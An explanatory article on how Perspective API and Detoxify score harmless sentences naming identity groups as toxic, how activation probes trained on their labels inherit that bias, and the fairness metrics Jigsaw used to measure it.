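# Biases of Perspective API and Detoxify as toxicity labelers, and how activation probes inherit them

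## What Perspective API, Detoxify and activation probes are

Perspective API and Detoxify are text classifiers that score how toxic a comment is from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs Perspective as an online service. Unitary, a content-moderation company, publishes Detoxify as a free software library. Researchers often use the two in place of human judges, so the classifiers' mistakes end up in the research. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that in 2017 users found Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a score of 87% and "I am a woman who is deaf" 77%. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* reports that "I am a man" scored low.

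Suppose a researcher wants to train an activation probe to detect toxicity. The probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text. The researcher collects sentences, scores them with Perspective, and labels those above 0.5 as toxic, including the sentence about the deaf woman. Training adjusts the probe to match these labels as closely as possible, so with enough such sentences in the data, the probe will also classify harmless remarks about deaf women as toxic, even if nothing is wrong with the language model itself.

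A *labelling classifier* is one whose output is used as the label for another model. Here it is Perspective, and the *threshold* is 0.5. *Identity terms* are words that name a group of people, such as "gay" and "deaf". An *identity-term false positive* is a harmless text that a classifier marks as toxic because it contains an identity term.

### Perspective API

Perspective grew out of work on Wikipedia's public talk pages, where editors discuss articles. That work used a classifier in place of human raters shortly before Perspective did. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) studied how common personal attacks were among 63 million talk-page comments, far too many to pay people to read. They hired crowd-workers to judge 115,737 of the comments, with at least ten workers per comment, then trained a simple classifier on the judgments and used it to label the rest. By their measurements,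 its labels were as good as the pooled opinion of three crowd-workers. The workers agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Jigsaw began in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace Perspective to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse does harm by driving people out of conversations. The service launched on 23 February 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that The New York Times and Wikipedia had by then worked with it for months, and Nieman Lab (2017) also listed The Guardian and The Economist as testers. Perspective appealed to newspapers because moderating comments took so much work. According to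 Google's *When computers learn to swear*, moderators at the Times reviewed about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop quote a looser instruction given to the crowd-workers who produced the training labels. Under that instruction, a comment qualified if it was rude *or* "otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave, so rudeness alone was enough. Workers saw each comment without the conversation around it and rated it on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Jigsaw then merged the ratings into a single label.

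Toxicity is the main attribute that Perspective scores. Jigsaw also lists severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Eight more experimental attributes imitate the tags of New York Times moderators, such as "unsubstantial". Researchers mostly use only the toxicity score.

On Detoxify's GitHub page, a user quotes Perspective's documentation as saying that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. On that reading, the score doesn't measure severity, so a comment that every reader finds mildly rude should score higher than a vile one that half of them don't understand.

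Researchers disagree about whether a Perspective score can be read as a probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how readily language models produce toxic text, treats it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which no real forum resembles. Both can be right, because the probability that a comment is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are where it was posted. If 0.8 is the correct probability in an even mix, the odds are 4 to 1 that the comment is toxic. If only 1 comment in 100 is toxic and everything else is equal, the odds for the same comment fall to 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. (Wulczyn and colleagues found attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen talk-page comments, so 1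 in 100 is not an extreme case.) Most research avoids the problem by labeling text as toxic when its score reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 in *RealToxicityPrompts* and 0.7 in other work.

Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021. It was free and eventually covered 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study it. Of these, 18 critique Perspective and 83 test it as a baseline. The other 140 use it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discourse, and 29 to filter training text for language models.

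Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no help with migration. Jigsaw has retrained the model over the years, often without notice, so published scores come from different versions. Nobody will be able to recompute them after the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a partial record.

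### Detoxify

After the early complaints about identity terms, Jigsaw ran three public competitions on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where programmers compete to build the best model for a given dataset. The team at Unitary noticed that none of the resulting models were public, so in 2020 Unitary's Laura Hanu and James Thewlis used ideas from the best entries to train a model for each competition, and released all three. Each model started as a neural network already trained on general text, and learned to detect toxicity from its competition's comments. The details below come from Jigsaw's *Research* page and the documentation of Unitary's *Detoxify*.

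| Jigsaw competition | Task | Comments | Detoxify model | Starting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Comment Classification Challenge (2018) | Recognise kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults | About 160,000 from Wikipedia talk pages | original | BERT |
| Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification (2019) | Recognise toxicity without penalising mentions of identities | About 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017 | unbiased | RoBERTa |
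| Multilingual Toxic Comment Classification (2020) | Classify comments in several languages from English training data | Both of the above | multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa |

At first, each Detoxify model was trained on data from one competition. Since September 2021 the "unbiased" model has used comments from both of the first two competitions, and since October 2021 the multilingual model, which covers seven languages, has used translations of both. Readers therefore can't tell which of several classifiers a paper used if its only description is "we labelled the data with Detoxify". According to Unitary's *Detoxify* model card on Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, the copies there give different results from the library. Yet the "unbiased" copy alone is listed with about 75,000 downloads in a month. Still, anyone can store a copy of Detoxify and get the same scores from it years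 later, which was never possible with Perspective.

Perspective and Detoxify share much of their training data, including Wikipedia talk-page comments. Perspective's developers added comments from The New York Times and other news sites, which remain proprietary, and VentureBeat reported that datasets such as Civil Comments also underpin Jigsaw's products. For both tools, crowd-workers recruited by Jigsaw rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Usually about ten people rated a comment, though some comments had far more raters. Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus* explains that a Civil Comments label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, and Perspective's documentation describes its score in a similar way.

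Detoxify thus inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity along with its data, as Hartmann and colleagues also note. Agreement between the two classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct. When both give a harmless sentence a high score, the two errors may well have the same source.

### Activation probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*, and in a large model each list has thousands of them. To get a single list for the whole text, a researcher picks one layer and either keeps the last token's activations or averages over all tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining tokens and found that last-token probes did consistently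 badly on its task, while a plain average came close to the best.

Call the resulting list of numbers the vector **a**. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which has one weight for each number in **a** and one constant *b*. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = **w** · **a** + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *p* is the probe's probability that the text is toxic, and *y* is the label, 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. The penalty for a text is −log *p* if *y* is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) if *y* is 0, so a confident wrong answer gets a large penalty. Fitting the probe means choosing the **w** and *b* that give the smallest total penalty, usually including an extra penalty for large weights. This leaves the language model unchanged.

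With gradient descent, the simplest way of doing this, each text shifts the weights by a small multiple of (*y* − *p*)**a**. Suppose the probe currently gives the sentence about the deaf woman a score of 0.1. If the sentence has the correct label, 0, then *y* − *p* is −0.1 and the weights barely change. If Perspective has labelled it toxic, *y* − *p* is 0.9 and the weights change much more, raising the score of that sentence and of every text with similar activations. The procedure uses only the vector and the label, and neither indicates that the label is wrong.

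Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 as a diagnostic, to find out what information one can read from each layer of a network. Researchers have since turned them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. Probes are attractive for this because they use activations the language model computes anyway, so they add almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language models that act as monitors, and perform about as well as a medium-sized one.

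Probes do need labels, though, often thousands of them, partly because a probe can fit a small set of texts perfectly without learning anything real. If the vector has 4,000 numbers and the researcher has 1,000 labelled texts, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce every label exactly, even if the labels came from coin flips. A perfect fit on so few texts is very little evidence that the probe works, so the researcher needs more texts, with some kept out of training to test it.

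This argument is easy to overstate, because the penalty on large weights rules out many of the useless solutions and some concepts are easy to find in the activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fit a probe for harmful requests with only 100 labelled examples per class. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained each of their toxicity probes on 500 samples labelled by Detoxify's RoBERTa model at a threshold of 0.5. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used only one to ten positive examples in a spam-detection task. They got better probes on average by adding 1,750 negative examples than by keeping the classes equal in size.

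A few hundred labels, or a few positives among many negatives, may therefore be enough to fit the probe, but someone has to find the positives first. Attacks make up 0.9% of Wikipedia comments, so a researcher who wants 100 of them from a random sample must have about 11,000 comments labeled. With ten raters per comment, that takes 110,000 human judgments. Wulczyn and colleagues shortened the search by adding comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacks, 16.9% of which were attacks, but the resulting sample no longer resembles ordinary discussion. When a language model has just generated the texts, as in Wehner and Fritz's work, there are no existing human labels to use. Perspective is an attractive alternative because it is free and answers a request in about 100 milliseconds, so with a sufficient quota it can score 11,000 comments in under 20 minutes.

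### False positives, false negatives and AUC

A small example can define the three numbers needed to judge a probe. Suppose people labeled four of nine texts toxic. A probe scores the toxic texts 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the non-toxic texts 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's *false positive rate*, the share of non-toxic texts it marks as toxic, is 1 in 5, or 20%. Its *false negative rate*, the share of toxic texts it marks as non-toxic, is 1 in 4, or 25%. The two trade off against each other, so raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to zero but raises the false negative rate to 50%.

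*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Four toxic and five non-toxic texts make 20 pairs. The toxic texts at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all five non-toxic ones, the one at 0.6 higher than four, and the one at 0.3 higher than three. The toxic text therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses AUC as its main measure of probes because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

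A probe can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. McKenzie and colleagues' favoured probe averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data, but at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

All three numbers also average over the whole test set, but errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. In the self-harm study, the false positives were mostly mental-health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. Many of the false negatives were posts in figurative language. An error that recurs on a recognisable kind of text is a *systematic error*. In the example above, suppose the non-toxic text with the score of 0.7 is the only one of the five that contains an identity term. The false positive rate is then 20% overall, but 100% for non-toxic texts that contain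 an identity term.

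## Why harmless sentences that name a group are scored as toxic

In August 2017 Wired magazine ranked Vermont as the US state with the most toxic online commenters. Wired had analysed 92 million comments from Disqus, a commenting service that used Perspective to judge toxicity. Vermont Public's *Making Sense of Data in the News* (2017) reported that some Vermonters doubted the data. One of them, the librarian Jessamyn West, typed short self-descriptions into Perspective. According to *Incident 13* in the AI Incident Database, "I am a man" scored 20%, "I am a man who is deaf" scored 70%, and "I am a woman who is deaf" scored 77%.

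Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported further tests, in which "I am a black sex worker" scored 89%. "People will die if they kill Obamacare", which doesn't name a group, scored 95%, so Perspective had other kinds of false positive too. The reporter noted that such errors could make a place where many people discuss race, sexuality or health care look full of trolls in Wired's ranking. Jigsaw replied that Perspective was a work in progress and that it expected false positives.

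### How a neutral word comes to predict toxicity

Jigsaw's researchers found the same problem in classifiers they had trained on Wikipedia comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The training data was 127,820 talk-page comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The researchers counted how often 51 identity terms (their charts show 50) appeared in these comments. "Gay" was in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

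From these frequencies, Bayes' theorem gives the share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic. The calculation also needs the overall share of toxic comments, which was 9.6% in a test set from the same source:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

About 640 of the 127,820 comments contain "gay", and about 370 of those are toxic. Guessing "toxic" for every comment that contains the word would therefore be right more often than not, and a classifier trained to match the labels learns the same pattern.

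The same calculation gives a wide range of values for other terms. The last column is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded, and the figure for "heterosexual" depends on two or three toxic comments.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
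| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Word vectors may contribute to these scores, along with word frequency. The code that Jigsaw released with Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis* uses GloVe vectors, which represent words that occur in similar contexts by similar numbers. A classifier that starts from them could apply what it has learned about "gay" to rarer words such as "lesbian".

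According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's training set had too few harmless comments with identity terms for race, religion or gender for a classifier to learn that the words themselves are neutral. Most comments with these terms really were toxic. Jigsaw audited the raters' labels before users complained and the training set again afterwards, and the labels were correct, so better labels wouldn't have solved the problem. A person familiar with Jigsaw similarly told Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, that comments with such phrases were very likely to contain swear words or other offensive language.

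"Most" is true of "gay" in the Wikipedia data but not of "Muslim" or "black", so Google may be describing the larger dataset behind Perspective. The claim that the labels were correct relies on Jigsaw's own audit. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, a page from Jigsaw's research project, says biased raters are hard to detect because the researchers usually know little about their raters, but argues that even perfectly representative raters wouldn't be enough. If every comment that mentions sexuality is a personal attack, a classifier trained on those comments will probably treat any discussion of sexuality as toxic.

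This error barely lowers accuracy on an ordinary test set. Only about 270 of the 127,820 comments, or 0.2%, contain "gay" and are harmless, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose just 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The error becomes common when someone applies the classifier to text with many harmless uses of the word, such as posts on a forum for gay users.

The imbalance in the Wikipedia data also appears in Civil Comments, the dataset Jigsaw used for its second competition. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) found that 14.9% of Civil Comments entries that mention an identity were toxic, against 6.8% of the others. The classifiers they trained on this data had false positive rates two to three times as high for comments that mention an identity.

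### Why short comments are worst

"I am a gay man" has only four words besides "gay", and they provide almost no evidence about toxicity to offset it. "Gay" is about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones (3% against 0.23%). In a simplified calculation, this raises the odds of toxicity from about 0.11 to 1.4, which is the 58% probability above. A paragraph-long comment might also include three words that are each twice as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones, perhaps "source" or "chapter". If each word counts as independent evidence, these three divide the odds by eight, and the probability of toxicity falls to about 15%.

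Toxic comments also tend to be shorter, so short comments that contain "gay" should be toxic even more often than 58% of the time, and a classifier can treat shortness itself as a sign of toxicity. Dixon and colleagues found that their classifier was sensitive to length. It was a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words.

Vasserman's slides about Jigsaw's work, *Conversation—AI*, list three false positives from a naively trained model. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46. At a threshold of 0.5, only the sentence about Muslims gets the correct label, by a margin of 0.04.

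### The first remedy: more harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues kept the existing labels and added harmless text. For each of the most skewed terms, they grouped the comments by length and calculated how many non-toxic examples each group needed to bring the term's toxic share down to the overall share at that length. Suppose 20% of all comments of a certain length are toxic, but 80 of the 100 that contain "gay" are. Adding 300 harmless texts with "gay" lowers the toxic share to 80 out of 400, or 20%, so the word no longer predicts the label at that length. If the researchers had ignored length, they might have added mostly long passages, and the classifier could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts while still associating it with toxicity in short ones.

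The team took the new examples from Wikipedia articles because harmless comments with these terms would have been hard to collect. Their rarity had caused the bias. The researchers assumed that text from published articles was non-toxic, and when they checked a sample of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were. They added 4,620 passages, which enlarged the training data by less than 4%. Most of these were probably for "gay". The data had only 640 comments with that word, and 370 of them were toxic. Lowering the toxic share to 9.6% would take about 3,850 comments, so the word alone needed roughly 3,000 additions.

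Any improvement might have come simply from having more data, or from the calm prose of an encyclopedia. The researchers therefore trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages of roughly the same length. They trained each version ten times because two runs on the same data can give somewhat different classifiers.

### Testing the remedy with templates

Ordinary comments contain few harmless uses of identity terms, so the researchers generated 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting the terms into templates. For the term "deaf", the harmless sentences include "I am a deaf person, ask me anything" and the toxic ones include "I hate all deaf". Every term appears in the same templates, so any difference in error rates between terms must come from how the classifier treats them.

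To summarise those differences, Dixon and colleagues defined the *false positive equality difference*:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over all identity terms *t*

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template set, and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences that contain the term *t*. If three terms appear in equal numbers of sentences and have false positive rates of 60%, 20% and 10%, the overall rate is 30%, and the distances from it are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. If a remedy lowers the 60% rate to 30%, the overall rate becomes 20% and the total distance falls to 0.2. The false negative version uses false negative rates instead. The researchers set each model's threshold at the score where its false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal.

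| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Targeted passages added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The targeted passages reduced the false positive difference by about 29% and the false negative difference by about 16%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. Random passages reduced neither, so the improvement came from giving the classifier harmless examples of the targeted words. The researchers acknowledge that the error rates were still uneven.

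The absolute totals are harder to interpret. A rate lies between 0 and 1, so each of the 50 or 51 terms can add at most 1 to the sum, and a single model can't reach 74.13. The most likely explanation is that the totals cover all ten training runs. A notebook from the same team, *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (2018), groups several runs of a model and reports one equality difference per group. If the totals do cover ten runs, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the remedy and about 10 or 11 points after it. The relative fall of 29% is the same either way, because any constant factor cancels out.

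A classifier can have a low equality difference and still produce many false positives. One that marks every sentence as toxic has a false positive rate of 100% for every term, and so a difference of zero. Reichert and colleagues saw a milder version of this after rebalancing the Civil Comments data. They used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, both with and without identities, and filled gaps with generated sentences. Before rebalancing, their logistic regression wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless comments that mention an identity and 1% of the rest. Afterwards it flagged 10% and 6%. The ratio between the groups shrank, but harmless comments that mention an identity became about three times as likely to be flagged as before, probably because half of the new training set was toxic. Dixon and colleagues avoided this side effect by adding only harmless text.

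Measured bias also depends on how the templates are worded. *Quantifying Social Biases* (2022) examined four language tasks, including toxicity detection, and found that measured bias varied considerably when researchers reworded existing templates but kept them similar to the originals. The 29% figure therefore applies to the particular sentences and researcher-chosen terms that produced it.

### Swapping one identity for another

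A more direct test changes only the identity term and compares the two scores. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a convolutional network on Wikipedia comments and found that it gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They call a classifier fair in this sense, which they name *counterfactual token fairness*, if no such swap changes its score by more than a small tolerance. The size of the problem for a text *x* is the average change over all its swapped versions *x′*:

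gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)|

Here *f* is the classifier's score. For short non-toxic comments from a real forum, the average gap was 0.14.

The researchers compared three ways of closing it. "Blindness" replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments with their original labels. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty during training whenever a comment and its swapped copy get different values of *z*, the total behind the score. All three kept the AUC on ordinary comments between 0.962 and 0.964, but they had very different effects on individual sentences:

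| "Some people are ..." | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness passes the swap test by giving the "gay" and "straight" sentences identical scores, but at a threshold of 0.5 it marks both as toxic. The original network classified the "straight" sentence correctly. A swap test only checks whether two scores are equal, so checking whether they are correct still requires labels.

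A large gap can also leave the labels unchanged. In a later test of Perspective, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reported 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "French man". The swap changes two things, so it can't separate the effect of "Black" from that of "woman". The first score is more than ten times the second, but both sentences would be labeled non-toxic at a threshold of 0.5. A smaller ratio can change the labels if the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, quotes early Perspective scores of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.2 for "I am a man".

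The *flip rate*, the share of texts whose label changes when the identity term changes, is a more useful measure for labelling. In the tutorial's classifier, removing gendered words flipped the labels of about 13% of comments about women and 14% of those about men. Logit pairing reduced both rates by about 90%.

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the score. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a classifier that treats them alike will either miss the insult or flag the harmless phrase. Garg and colleagues found that their strictest version of logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original network had caught. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of them the toxicity depended on which group the comment named. When they applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, the network still learned to treat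 the terms as nearly interchangeable, even in insults.

Other swaps produce nonsense or change only part of the reference to a group. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and replacing "black" with "white" in "black power" gives a phrase with a very different political meaning. A program that replaces one word at a time won't turn "Christians go to church" into its counterpart, "Jews go to temple".

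The remedies are also limited by their list of terms. Garg and colleagues kept 12 identity terms out of training to test whether the remedies would carry over to them. The original network had an average gap of 0.091 on these terms. Blindness left it at 0.090, and the best version of logit pairing reduced it only to 0.076, though it had almost eliminated the gap on the terms used in training. Even after these early remedies, *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cited evidence that Perspective still over-moderates LGBTQIA+ communities and counter-speech (replies that push back against hate).

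## How Jigsaw measured the bias and what remained after its fix

By 2019 Jigsaw had added harmless text to the training data of Perspective's original toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, and trained a new version, TOXICITY@6. AUC on an ordinary test set barely changes with identity-term false positives, so the team needed a more sensitive measure to find out how much bias the new version had removed.

For example, in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, and it reached an AUC of 0.940 on 20,000 others. About 18,400 of the test comments are non-toxic, and at most 129 of those mention gay or lesbian people, so they appear in at most 0.7% of the pairs of toxic and non-toxic comments used to compute the AUC. Even if the classifier scored all of them above every toxic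 comment, the AUC would fall by no more than 0.007. When Surana compared only these non-toxic comments with toxic comments about other subjects, the toxic comment scored higher in just 80% of pairs.

### Pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues had tried to solve this by giving the group more weight. Their *pinned AUC* is the AUC on a mixture of the test comments that mention the group and an equally large random sample of the whole test set, so at least half of the comments in the mixture mention the group.

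Jigsaw's researchers soon found a flaw in pinned AUC. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that it also depends on what share of the group's test comments are toxic. Of the template sentences, 1,514 contain "gay", and half of those are toxic. In each of 100 trials, the researchers deleted a random half of the harmless "gay" sentences. On average, TOXICITY@1's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier hadn't changed. It looked less biased only because the test had fewer of the sentences it scored badly.

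The reason is that pinned AUC is an average of four AUCs, one for each way of pairing a toxic sentence with a harmless one, weighted by each kind's share of the pairs. The table shows the calculation for "gay", using the team's published values for the last three rows. The first value, 0.95, is assumed because Dixon and colleagues' similar model had an AUC of about that on the templates.

| Toxic sentence from | Harmless sentence from | AUC | Weight when half the "gay" sentences are toxic | Weight when two thirds are |
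|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | Whole test set | 0.95 | 25% | 26% |
| "Gay" sentences | "Gay" sentences | 0.98 | 25% | 23% |
| "Gay" sentences | Whole test set | 1.00 | 25% | 34% |
| Whole test set | "Gay" sentences | 0.57 | 25% | 17% |

The weighted averages are 0.875 and 0.91, almost exactly the published figures. All of the bias is in the last row, and deleting harmless sentences reduces that row's weight. Templates avoid this problem because they give every term the same share of toxic sentences, but in real comments the share differs between groups.

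### Five measures instead of one

The obvious fix is to report the AUCs separately, which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) does for the three that involve the group. In the metrics' names, "positive" means toxic, "subgroup" means comments that mention the group, and "background" means all other comments.

- **Subgroup AUC** is the probability that a toxic comment about the group scores higher than a harmless comment about the group.
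- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) is the probability that a toxic comment about something else scores higher than a harmless comment about the group. Identity-term false positives lower it.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) is the probability that a toxic comment about the group scores higher than a harmless comment about something else. It falls when the classifier underrates abuse of the group.

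Eight invented scores are enough to calculate all three:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.95, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.4 |
| About something else | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1 |

For BPSN AUC, the toxic scores are 0.9 and 0.6 and the harmless ones are 0.7 and 0.4. Of the four pairs, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so BPSN AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. The AUC over all 16 pairs is 15/16, or 0.94, so the problem is easy to miss from that number alone.

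The other two measures compare comments that have the same label. At any one threshold, the equality gap is the difference between the group's rate of correct labels and the background's, for toxic or for harmless comments. The *Average Equality Gap* extends this to all thresholds, and it reduces to a simple probability:

Negative AEG = P(a harmless comment about the group scores higher than a harmless background comment) − ½

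The Positive AEG is the same measure, calculated on toxic comments. Both metrics range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither set tends to score higher. In the example, both harmless comments about the group score higher than both of the other harmless comments, so the Negative AEG is 0.5, the maximum. The Positive AEG is 0.25.

Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of bias to see which measures would react:

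| Simulated scores for the group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG | Positive AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and harmless comments partly mixed up | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| More spread out, with the same average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

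In the first row, one threshold can still separate toxic from harmless comments for everyone, so the AUCs stay near 1 and the shift is visible only in the gaps. In the last row, none of the five measures changes. When the researchers gave the group far more toxic comments than harmless ones, the values for "much too high" stayed the same, a stability that pinned AUC lacked.

### Real comments with identity labels

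The templates contain only the identity terms their writers chose to include. For a broader test, Jigsaw used Civil Comments. According to TensorFlow's page for the dataset, the comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language news sites. Raters judged the toxicity of all 1.8 million comments. For 450,000 of them, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list of identities.

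These labels also capture references that a search for identity terms would miss, such as a remark about "same-sex marriage" or about people without religious faith. They describe the people a comment mentions, not its author. The 450,000 comments are not a random sample, because Jigsaw used models trained on earlier identity labels to choose some of them, so that raters would often see identities mentioned.

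Raters found 8.0% of all the comments toxic. The share was 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people, 22.8% for heterosexuality and 28.4% for homosexuality. A mention of homosexuality therefore predicts toxicity in this data, but more than 70% of the comments that mention it were not rated toxic.

All five measures assume that the test labels are correct. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely partly on having many raters per comment. But *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) found that most Civil Comments entries have only four or six raters, fewer than the ten or so that Jigsaw often used. With four raters, one changed vote can move a comment across the 50% line between non-toxic and toxic.

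### TOXICITY@1 against TOXICITY@6

On the 77,000 template sentences, the new version was far better for the terms with the worst false positives:

| Term | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@6 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@1 | Negative AEG, TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
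| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

A harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else in 57% of pairs in TOXICITY@1 and 9% in TOXICITY@6. For "gay", the share fell from 43% to 16%.

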